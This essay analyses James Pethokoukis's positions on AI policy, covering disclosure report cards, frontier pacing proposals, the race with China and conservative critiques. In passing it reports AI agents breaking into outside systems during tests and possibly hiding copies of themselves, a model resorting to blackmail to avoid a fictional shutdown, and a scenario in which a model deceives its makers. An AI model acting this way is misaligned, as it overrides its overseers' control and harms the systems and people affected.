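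Miller's argument is a serious problem for relying on existing law. Courts can make a company pay for fraud after the event, but nobody can sue after extinction, and a smaller disaster could still cost far more than the company owns. His 90 percent figure depends on the disputed claim that people will lose control of any AI smarter than they are, but his argument about externalities doesn't depend on that claim and would hold even if the figure were 1 percent.

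Miles Brundage, a policy researcher formerly at OpenAI, thinks the United States mostly doesn't have to choose between safety and progress for now. He argues that it could reduce the risks of AI and increase the benefits at once, because it is neglecting both cheap precautions and valuable uses. He wants outside audits and rules that get stricter as models become more capable, and he prefers California's SB 53, a transparency law for frontier developers, to broader bills such as Colorado's. Graduated rules largely answer the worry that regulation protects incumbents. A rule that applies only to the most capable models costs a start-up nothing until it builds one, and by then it can afford an auditor.

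Samuel Hammond distinguishes adopting AI from developing it at the frontier, which affects how much benefit would be lost to a delay. Most of the gains Pethokoukis expects come from firms, hospitals and laboratories using AI, which Hammond would make easier by removing old rules. Hammond expects AI to produce so many applications that the FDA's drug approval process breaks down, which is a good reason not to copy that process. At the frontier, he worries most about models that act on their own. Easy adoption and close oversight can conflict, because a hospital may want a model that officials are holding back, but older models would remain available during a delay at the frontier.

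Pethokoukis's report card is already close to what Brundage wants. The hard question is what happens when an auditor finds something alarming and the company releases the model anyway.

### Testing the report card on the 2026 break-ins

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic later disclosed that its own models had broken into outside systems during tests. One observer quoted by Platformer thought OpenAI's agents also had enough access to hide copies of themselves inside OpenAI, but doubted that they had.

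OpenAI had not yet released the model involved, so an FDA-style review of finished models before release would have come too late, as would a report card published on release day. This weakens the case for approval as much as the case for disclosure, since both usually focus on the moment when the public gets access.

A report card covering the company's everyday practices might have done better, because it would have described how OpenAI isolated agents during dangerous tests and who watched them. But a reviewer who just read the documents could have confirmed only that a policy existed. The reviewer would have had to try to break the isolation, on an unreleased model, before July, to find out whether it worked. Even then, a warning would have prevented the break-in only if OpenAI had acted on it or someone else could have forced the company to stop.

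In *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026), the policy writer Anton Leicht doubts that regular reports can keep up, given how much could go wrong between two quarterly reports in 2027. Prompt incident reports would help other laboratories fix the same weakness, but only after the first break-in. OpenAI did report its incident to the European Union's AI Office, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*. The paper also finds important gaps in the European duty to report and cites doubts about whether American state laws would cover such events.

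Some of Pethokoukis's proposal is already law. California, New York and Illinois require developers to publish a safety framework, as the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* notes, and California passed its law ten months before the Hugging Face break-in. Verification is still missing, and the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, would assign it to independent organisations. But *AI Regulation*, a Stanford paper, warns that some disclosures require information nobody can collect, and that agencies need technical experts to check the rest. Lawfare adds that laboratories have no clear business reason to reveal some of what regulators need to know about training.

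A report card would have made a difference in July only if auditors had been inside the laboratory and free to test its defences. That is compatible with what Pethokoukis proposed, but much more intrusive than the name "report card" suggests.

### His quarrel with the doomers

Pethokoukis also thinks people who warn of extinction are making good policy harder. According to Personal Learnings, he argued in September 2025 that loud predictions of doom make people fatalistic. People who doubt they will live to enjoy the future have less reason to invest in it, so belief in a catastrophe can discourage the work that would prevent one. He wanted warnings to come with constructive policies.

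The mechanism does apply to distant benefits. If people expect a 1 percent chance of extinction every year, a benefit thirty years away is worth about a quarter less to them. But the same reasoning barely discourages preventing a disaster that might come within five years, because the benefit would come just as soon. Events in 2026 don't look much like fatalism either. People were organising against data centres, which they would hardly do if they had given up on the future. In August Pethokoukis wrote in Faster, Please! that the industry could mostly blame itself for public hostility, because laboratory heads had spent years predicting a "white-collar bloodbath" and worse.

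That same month, in *AI frontier models as America's new frontier* (2026), he blamed a different group, professional activists. He wrote that ordinary opponents of data centres worry about power, land and water, while the activists see the buildings as a way to attack the whole AI revolution. He considers carbon pollution a real problem, but he argues that the same "constellation of interests" that demanded social upheaval to stop climate change now presents AI as the "Final Boss for our species". In September, in *AI Techno-Panic Finds a Home in the Abundance Movement* (2026), he called demands for a permanent ban on superintelligence inevitable, because some people across the political spectrum dislike the risk and disruption that come with market capitalism.

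Explaining why someone is afraid doesn't show that the fear is mistaken. His explanation may be right about many activists, but it fits some of the most worried people badly. Miller is a free-market economist, and many of those now asking for a slowdown build frontier models.

Pethokoukis takes the danger more seriously than this rhetoric implies. In July 2025 he discussed a study by RAND, a research organisation, of how AI might cause extinction through nuclear war, engineered pandemics or runaway climate engineering. He found the scenarios implausible but not impossible, and thought governments should prepare for them. A week later he called President Trump's AI plan necessary but insufficient, because it did not address how to govern AGI and superintelligence.

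His *Cold War lessons* essay begins with a test in which an Anthropic model resorted to blackmail when faced with a fictional shutdown. Pethokoukis admits that, as far as he knows, "there's no proven method for aligning an agent that is smarter than us", and he supports public funding for alignment research. He still wants American companies to "keep pushing forward", because the decisive moment might be two years away, or ten, or in the next century, and he won't accept a pause of unknown length.

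That position works only if someone can recognise the decisive moment before it passes and act on it. Both are hard in AI 2027, the scenario he was discussing, because the most advanced model deceives its makers and competition pushes them to continue. He agreed that the slowdown in that scenario would be difficult to achieve, which seems to be a reason to prepare for one early.

### Racing China, and talking to it

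Pethokoukis's strongest reason not to pause AI development is China. In *Yes, deep concern about China should influence AI policy in Washington* (2026), he asks readers to imagine that a Chinese company had unveiled the first powerful chatbot in late 2022, with American efforts a year or two behind. In that scenario, America gets social media and "Communist China gets 'humanity's last invention.'" According to Personal Learnings, he wrote in July 2025 that a world in which China developed AGI would be "far worse and possibly irreparable" for human freedom.

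This is a serious argument, but it has the same form as the doomer argument he resists. In both, an irreversible loss justifies burdensome precautions now, even when nobody knows how likely the loss is. Someone who accepts that reasoning about Chinese domination needs a further reason to reject it about losing control of AI.

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* disputes the premise. China's main AI plan doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence and focuses on spreading AI through the economy. Beijing has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power for an AGI project. American companies have used the race to argue for contracts and against regulation, including a California bill that would have required safety tests. The article's case isn't conclusive, since China's latest five-year plan does mention exploring paths to general AI, and the heads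 of several Chinese companies say they want to build it. Transformer discloses that its main funder focuses on catastrophic risks, so both sides have backers with a stake in the debate.

The greater worry is that Americans' belief in a race will create one. Ryan Fedasiuk, an AEI fellow who does think there is a race, told Pethokoukis on the Faster, Please! podcast that the unveiling of Mythos "sent a real tremor" through China's security establishment and made people there ask when they could build their own. Each side then has less time to test its models because it fears the other won't wait. An OpenAI researcher quoted in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) warned that this fear could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks.

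Winning the AI race might not end the danger. Gwern, in *'Winning' AI Arms Races*, asks what the winner should do with a lead of a year or two, since the loser will soon catch up unless someone stops it. Dan Hendrycks, another of Pethokoukis's guests, expects that rivals would sabotage a country close to AI dominance. In RAND war games that Pethokoukis wrote about in March 2026, players were strikingly willing to escalate when they couldn't tell who had attacked them.

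His own Cold War history supports the critics. He cites the strategist James Schlesinger, who noticed that American analysts assumed the Soviets thought as they did. Americans rushed to build bombers and missiles to close gaps that turned out to be imaginary. Soviet planners, still haunted by the German invasion of 1941, had invested in shorter-range weapons for a war in Europe. The American government would be repeating the mistake if it raced against a Chinese AGI project that it had mostly imagined.

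Pethokoukis concludes that Washington and Beijing should talk as soon as possible about what each believes AGI would mean and how it might act. Miller goes further, seeing cooperation with China as the only real way out. Axios reported in September 2026 that the United States had announced a dialogue with China on AI, so policy has moved towards Pethokoukis's advice on this point.

### Pacing the frontier

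In late July 2026, more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter stating that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asking the US government to support an international effort to develop them. Fist and Khan later counted over 1,300 signatures and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had both expressed support. The signers don't all want the same thing. One OpenAI employee compared the coming acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. In a comment that Zvi quotes in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Ball, who also signed, said he had in mind a temporary slowdown to a pace "still much faster than even today's rate".

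Pethokoukis responded within days with a post titled "Yes, fear of self-improving AI might actually lead to a slowdown". In *FP! Week In Review #43* (2026), he wrote that he had been "deeply skeptical" of a slowdown because Washington had failed to regulate social media, politics was polarised, AI's potential benefits were too great, China was competing, and the Trump administration couldn't manage a major governance effort. Now the chief executives' warnings, the backlash against data centres, the Hugging Face break-in and the letter made him wonder whether one might happen. He speculated that forecasters had been pushing back their dates for AGI because they already expected some pacing.

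This was a forecast about politics, and he repeated that he favours continued progress. But he accepted that the companies face a collective action problem, in which each would lose out by slowing down alone. If so, voluntary restraint won't solve it, and only a government or an agreement among governments could.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the same case more forcefully on 12 September, writing that "we must slow the pace" at which companies improve their models. The Washington Free Beacon's *Hey Dario* (2026) reported his statement with scorn. On 15 September AEI published Pethokoukis's "Losing the AGI Race to China Would Be Bad". Within the week he criticized superintelligence bans, though Amodei had not asked for a permanent ban.

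Amodei's position has moved well beyond a report card. He had earlier wanted to begin with transparency and use what it revealed to write stricter rules later. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* objected that California took almost three years after ChatGPT to pass a light disclosure law, while Amodei expected powerful AI in one or two. His second essay, on 30 November, proposes mandatory outside testing, evaluators with roughly the access of employees, and a government power to block both releases and internal use. It also proposes that a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimated the effects in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026):

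| Waiting period for each new model | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days, as Amodei proposes | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14 days, as Anthropic is trying | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

These are middle estimates from a model with wide uncertainty, but they give a rough idea of the cost. If the extra 1.5 percentage points of yearly growth that Pethokoukis has imagined arrived four months late, the economy would afterwards be about half a percent smaller than otherwise, a loss of $125 billion a year in a $25 trillion economy. That probably overstates the loss, because customers could use each new model during the waiting period.

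Lifland thinks the proposal is far too weak. The AI Futures Project would pause AI research as soon as possible, try hard to reach a deal with China, and resume slowly if that failed. It expects safe superintelligence to require many years of slowdown, much longer than America's lead. In *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues argue that pacing American AI development would slow China too, since Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from or steal. Their options include letting companies use only models at least nine months old for AI research, and capping the risk each company may create, for example at 1 percent existential risk a month. That cap would still allow about 11 percent over a year.

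Another of their options would require companies to use perhaps 70 percent of their computing power to serve outside customers and 25 percent for safety work that they publish, leaving at most 5 percent for everything else. This might suit Pethokoukis better than he would expect. Frontier research would slow sharply, but businesses would get more AI to use, and the growth he hopes for depends on businesses using it. The rule would be hard to enforce because auditors would need extensive access to check how companies used their computing power.

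Leicht argues that pacing AI development could be good policy even for accelerationists. If AI develops so fast that it frightens politicians, they may shut down a laboratory or ban new models, and he doubts that fear of China will still stop them. The export controls of June 2026, imposed with ninety minutes' notice, came close to such a step.

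## Conservative critics and his reply

The export controls of June 2026 came from a Republican administration, and parts of the American right have come to distrust AI as much as the left does. Pethokoukis therefore has to defend his programme to fellow conservatives, some of whom doubt that it is conservative.

### What he wants to conserve

Pethokoukis calls himself an "American-style conservative". According to The Dispatch, he mainly means that he supports classical liberalism, the tradition of individual and especially economic freedom. He also includes "social dynamism", people's ability to change their economic standing.

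When an interviewer from The Hub suggested in 2023 that "conservative futurist" was an oxymoron, Pethokoukis agreed that it was "like military intelligence". He then cited Edmund Burke, the founding thinker of modern conservatism, who held that the living have obligations to both the dead and the unborn. Pethokoukis concludes that conservatives should value what earlier generations achieved and build on it. He wants government to maintain an "ecology of possibility" in which his children have as many opportunities as possible, rather than plan a particular future.

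This argument works better in the United States than it would in much of Europe. A European conservative may want to protect a throne or an established church, but Americans inherited a liberal constitution and a commercial society, and conserving those also protects the process that keeps changing everything else.

His model is Ronald Reagan, who loved Thomas Paine's line about having the power "to begin the world over again". But in a passage of the book reprinted in Faster, Please!'s *FP! Week In Review #45*, Pethokoukis wonders whether Reagan was "a genetic error in the DNA code of American conservatism". The joke is a significant concession, because if his best example is an exception, most conservatives are not futurists. Pethokoukis has little in common with Donald Trump's conservatism, which he called "drawbridge-up conservatism".

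Robert Bellafiore, reviewing the book in *Accelerating to Where?* for The New Atlantis, points out that the definition fits Obama and Hillary Clinton voters as well as it fits Republicans. Pethokoukis might be pleased, since he imagines a "Progress and Prosperity Party" that draws on both sides. The American Conservative's reviewer, in *Where Did It All Go Wrong?*, welcomes Pethokoukis's optimism and his grasp of material progress, both of which the modern right lacks, but calls the result "liberal futurism". The reviewer objects to his support for free trade and open immigration, and argues that Reagan helped cause the stagnation Pethokoukis laments by weakening the state and encouraging companies to live off patents and finance instead of making things.

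### Disputes that evidence could settle

The reviewers disagree about government. James B. Meigs, a former editor of *Popular Mechanics*, reviewed the book warmly for the Washington Examiner. His one reservation was that Pethokoukis is too fond of big federal projects like Apollo. The Dispatch's reviewer, who works at the pro-growth Institute for Progress and agrees that growth is essential, objects that Pethokoukis treats belief in markets as the test of a conservative even though many of his favourite successes relied on the state. Military research money produced the internet, government payments supported SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, and Operation Warp Speed hurried Covid vaccines to market.

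The American Conservative's reviewer goes further and finds no hint in the book that the state could help with large projects in future. That is hard to reconcile with Pethokoukis's plan to double research spending. He also told The Hub that a moonshot for carbon capture might make sense and that government would have to take part in settling Mars. He does oppose officials steering industries. The Dispatch's examples still count against his free-market language, but in the SpaceX and vaccine programmes the government paid for results and left much of the work to companies, an arrangement that Meigs praises.

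Bellafiore questions whether growth relieves social conflict. Enlightenment writers believed in *doux commerce*, the idea that trade makes people gentler by giving them a reason to get along with those they dislike. Bellafiore says Pethokoukis believes in "doux technologie". He thinks the book replaces arguments about what people should want with calculations about how to get it, in the hope that Americans will stop fighting about religion and gender and cure cancer together. His counterexample is the subsidies for American chip factories. The Commerce Department required recipients to provide child care, which helped some workers but made the factories harder to build, so someone still had to choose between two good things.

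Growth makes quarrels over money easier to settle, because one group can gain without another losing, but it does much less to settle other quarrels. The 1960s were among the fastest-growing decades of the twentieth century, and Americans still fought over Vietnam and civil rights. New technology also creates new disputes. Bellafiore lists surveillance, AI-generated pornography and artificial wombs, and a richer country would still have to decide what to do about each.

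Jay W. Richards of the Heritage Foundation raises birth rates in *A Future Fit for Conservatives*, his review of Pethokoukis's book for the Acton Institute's Religion & Liberty Online. The institute promotes both religion and free markets. Richards argues that having children is the best sign of faith in the future, and that people have large families because of religious belief, not wealth or cheerful science fiction. Americans are rich but have too few children to replace themselves.

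Pethokoukis has since addressed birth rates. According to Personal Learnings, in June 2025 he named three long shots that might raise them: a religious revival, free time and abundance from AI, and a sense of purpose from settling space. In March 2026 he discussed a study in which a 10-point rise in "thriving" was associated with a 7 to 9 percent rise in fertility. The study supports his belief that people need an attractive picture of the future, though it doesn't show that technology can provide one. He also warned that anxiety about AI could lower birth rates before abundance raises them, which is a reason to worry about speeding up AI.

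### What is worth wanting

Richards agrees with nearly all of Pethokoukis's economics and doesn't expect AI to wipe out humanity or make half the population obsolete. But he calls the book "half a loaf" because it gives readers no reason to want a future. The book opens with the astronomer Carl Sagan's reflection on a photograph of Earth as a speck of dust in a sunbeam. Richards notes that Pethokoukis leaves out the ending, where Sagan writes that nothing suggests help will come from elsewhere "to save us from ourselves". Richards thinks this is about as Down Wing as a view of human life can be. Pethokoukis, who worries about asteroids, could read the same line as a reason to build defences against them, but that wouldn't answer Richards's question about what survival is for.

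Bellafiore thinks the answer has to come partly from the past. He admires the book's attention to the stories that shape what people build, and thinks adopting many of its proposals would make America stronger. But he sees Pethokoukis as a follower of Prometheus, who defied the gods to give people fire. He prefers Janus, the Roman god with one face turned to the past and one to the future. Medieval masons worked on cathedrals they would never see finished because they had inherited the project and trusted their descendants to continue it. People who expect their grandchildren to start from scratch have little reason to begin projects that take generations.

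Pethokoukis can fairly reply that he looks back constantly, mostly to the 1950s and 1960s. However, he uses the past as proof of what Americans can achieve, while Bellafiore wants it to guide what they should try to achieve. The New Atlantis' *Can There Be a Conservative Futurism?* suggests what that guidance might produce. Starting from Jewish and Christian ideas about creation, it recommends building materials that last for centuries, digital storage that nobody can quietly edit, and settling space. Pethokoukis would like most of these proposals. But the essay would also let a town refuse to pay for servers that run immersive simulated worlds, if residents thought those worlds would harm their children.

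The Dispatch's reviewer argues that people usually object to a particular product rather than to technology in general, and want to know whether it will replace them or damage something they love. Videoconferencing is easy to defend to conservatives because it lets parents work at home, but artificial wombs are harder to defend. Pethokoukis answers such doubts mainly by calling for more inspiring films and world's fairs. The reviewer credits him with describing the "Engels' pause", when the Industrial Revolution impoverished many English workers, but finds that the book offers little to workers in that position now.

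### Conti's case against AI

Gregory Conti, who teaches politics at Princeton, is much more hostile. In *The AI Apocalypse Is Already Here*, published in Compact in July 2026, he argues that AI will destroy the American way of life even if it never escapes human control. He wants to end the pursuit of superintelligence and limit the spread of "anthropomorphic" AI, which imitates human personality and competes with human writers and artists.

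Conti begins with language, which classical and Christian thinkers held set human beings apart, so he sees a machine that writes as more than a better calculator. Readers now have to wonder whether a person wrote what they are reading. He asks them to imagine finding letters from a dead grandmother and then learning that she had access to Gemini, Google's chatbot. She might have written every word herself, but her family could never be sure.

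Conti also says that cheating has made it pointless to assign essays, which were the best way for students to find out what they thought. A student who asks a chatbot whether equality matters more than liberty skips working out his own view, the only part that nobody else can do for him. Conti worries that shy, careful people will lose out, because charm and quick talk will count for more if good prose no longer proves that someone has thought hard.

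In his view, AI makes people both more alike and more isolated. Chatbots give everyone similar, average answers, while endless made-to-order entertainment leaves people with fewer books and songs in common.

He also doesn't think people can just decline to use it. Fifteen years ago, only a third of Americans with mobile phones had smartphones. Congress never required anyone to buy one, but many jobs and universities now effectively do. The legal scholar David Grewal calls this "network power": a standard spreads until refusing it puts people at too great a disadvantage, even if most would have preferred something else.

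His argument about capitalism depends more on forecasts. Following David Hume and John Locke, he says private property makes sense because goods are scarce and people have to work for them. If machines did nearly all the work, he argues, most people would live on government payments, and their income would depend little on their effort. A government that no longer needed its citizens as taxpayers or soldiers would also have less reason to respect their rights.

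Unlike the opponents Pethokoukis usually describes, Conti rejects degrowth, thinks critics exaggerate AI's environmental harm, and defends capitalism. His remedy is the weakest part of the essay. He says conservatives who distrust regulators can't count on them to fix AI after it spreads, so they should reject it now. But officials would then have to decide which programs are too human-like and keep people from using them, which would take far more regulation than the approval system Pethokoukis opposes. Conti cites human cloning as a precedent, but far more people like chatbots than ever wanted to clone themselves.

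### How much the reply answers

In *Yes, conservatives can support advanced AI*, Pethokoukis (2026) wrote that he "couldn't disagree more". He introduced Compact as a magazine of "postliberal" thought, which rejects much of classical liberalism. That label doesn't fit Conti's essay well, since the essay relies on liberals such as John Stuart Mill and Alexis de Tocqueville and recommends spreading private property as widely as possible.

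One of the main arguments in his summary in Faster, Please! is that people still prize art made by human beings. They do, but the more they care who made something, the more it bothers them not to know. Someone reading a letter can't see who wrote it the way a concert audience can see the pianist. Pethokoukis also calls AI in education a solvable worry and a badly underrated chance to give students tutors. Schools can stop much of the cheating by having students write under supervision, but that would not bring back the long paper a student drafts and redrafts alone, which Conti thinks forms the mind.

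Pethokoukis's strongest argument is about work. Human effort has kept its value through 250 years of technological change, and economists who consider rapid AI progress still expect people to have plenty of work for decades. If they are right, most of Conti's argument about capitalism fails, and his fear that governments will stop needing their citizens is unfounded.

But Pethokoukis is also fairly relaxed about what would happen if they are wrong. According to Personal Learnings, he published an issue in November 2025 called "Thinking machines won't need us. And that's OK". It discussed a model by the economist Pascual Restrepo in which labour's share of income shrinks but people's incomes can keep rising. Conti thinks it is bad for people not to be needed, however much money they have, and better forecasts won't resolve that disagreement. Their views are closer than this suggests, though.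 In July 2025 Pethokoukis preferred Mark Zuckerberg's idea of AI that helps individuals pursue their own goals to visions in which machines do all the valuable work and people live on a basic income.

Pethokoukis also says Conti underestimates the real-world constraints on AI, and calls Conti's outlook "change-abhorrent conservatism". But the essay assignment collapsed within four years of ChatGPT's release, even though most firms were barely using AI. Conti also accepts some change. He compares society to a house that can survive a new wing or a new roof, but not being burned down and replaced overnight.

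None of this addresses Conti's point about opting out. That point should trouble a classical liberal more than most people, because the case for markets relies on free choice. Pethokoukis could say that a ban would take the choice away from everyone who wants AI. That is a good reply, but it requires weighing one group's freedom against another's, which is the kind of political choice Bellafiore says the book avoids.

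### His quarrel with the tech right

Pethokoukis also disagrees with some of the people who share his enthusiasm for AI. The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* describes an accelerationist camp centred on Silicon Valley, whose best-known members include David Sacks and Marc Andreessen. Some on this "tech right" think democracy is too slow. They want a president to govern like a chief executive, with a mandate from voters and few checks, so the country can build reactors and data centres.

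In November 2025 Pethokoukis replied with "I love progress, which is why I love liberal democracy". According to Personal Learnings, he argued that real acceleration has historically come from the freedoms that liberal democracy protects, not from strongmen who clear away obstacles. He had made a similar point about China to The Hub, saying he couldn't see creative people thriving in a surveillance state. In August 2025 he criticised Trump for taking a 10 percent government stake in the chipmaker Intel, because any "strategic" industry could now expect the same treatment.

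His argument is more convincing about invention than about construction. New ideas need people who are free to be wrong, but a government that ignores objections can build a familiar design quickly. China, for example, is building more than thirty reactors. Many of Pethokoukis's complaints about America are about slow construction. He would speed it up by changing the permitting laws, which requires winning votes.

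Compact's *AI and the Crisis of ‘Classical Liberalism’* argues that AI poses a problem for classical liberalism, the tradition Pethokoukis wants to conserve. Classical liberals leave companies alone because they fear concentrated power, but some people in the AI industry believe they are building a tool that could govern the world. Dean Ball, the article's main example of the problem, replied that he doesn't expect a single AI-run world order. He compared AI to the Industrial Revolution, which turned out well although reasonable people could have opposed it at the time. AEI itself has set up a Council on AI Ethics made up mostly of social conservatives.

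Pethokoukis's defence of liberal democracy also limits what he can do about critics like Conti. If they persuade enough voters to restrict AI, he can campaign to repeal the restrictions, but he has argued against giving a president the power to override the voters.
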